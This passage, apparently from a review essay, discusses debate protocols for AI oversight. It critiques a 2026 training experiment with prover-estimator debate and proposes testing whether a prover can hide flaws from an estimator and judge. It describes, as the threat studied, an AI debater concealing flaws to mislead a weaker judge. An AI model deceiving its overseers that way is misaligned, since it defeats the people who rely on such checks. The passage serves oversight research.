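*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) appears to report the only published attempt to train models under one of these protocols. Guan and Hou used prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. After every round of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, and after every fifth round they updated the prover using GRPO.

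Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were nearly all close to 50%.

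Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the protocol. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they describe the failures as structural rather than a result of the models' size. Their evidence can't really separate structure from size as the cause. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts will fail under any such protocol. Training was also short, since a 100-round run updates the prover only about 20 times, once every five rounds.

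The experiment also left out the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou neither planted hidden flaws nor measured whether the prover was hiding any. To represent stability, they had the judge check each final sub-claim several times and take the majority verdict. This makes individual verdicts more reliable, but stability concerns how much the conclusion depends on each sub-claim. Their paper came out a month before the corrected theorem, though the correction would probably have made little difference to a test like this.

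Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with Li and colleagues' protocol yet. The closest large-scale relative of doubly-efficient debate that they mention is the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, an AI system for mathematics, in which one model criticises a written proof and another criticises the criticism. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that ordinary debate helped a weaker judge more than hearing one AI system argue alone, provided the judge was capable enough. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether any of the new rules defeat a hidden flaw.

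Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and testing hidden flaws only once the rest works. The test with two secret primes would be a good first test of those flaws, because the right probabilities are known. With 1,024 equally likely ranges, the estimator should give each a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the smaller factor, and the prover should then gain nothing on average by disputing them. If a trained prover still gained on average, either the estimator had not learned the right probabilities or the location of the factor had leaked.
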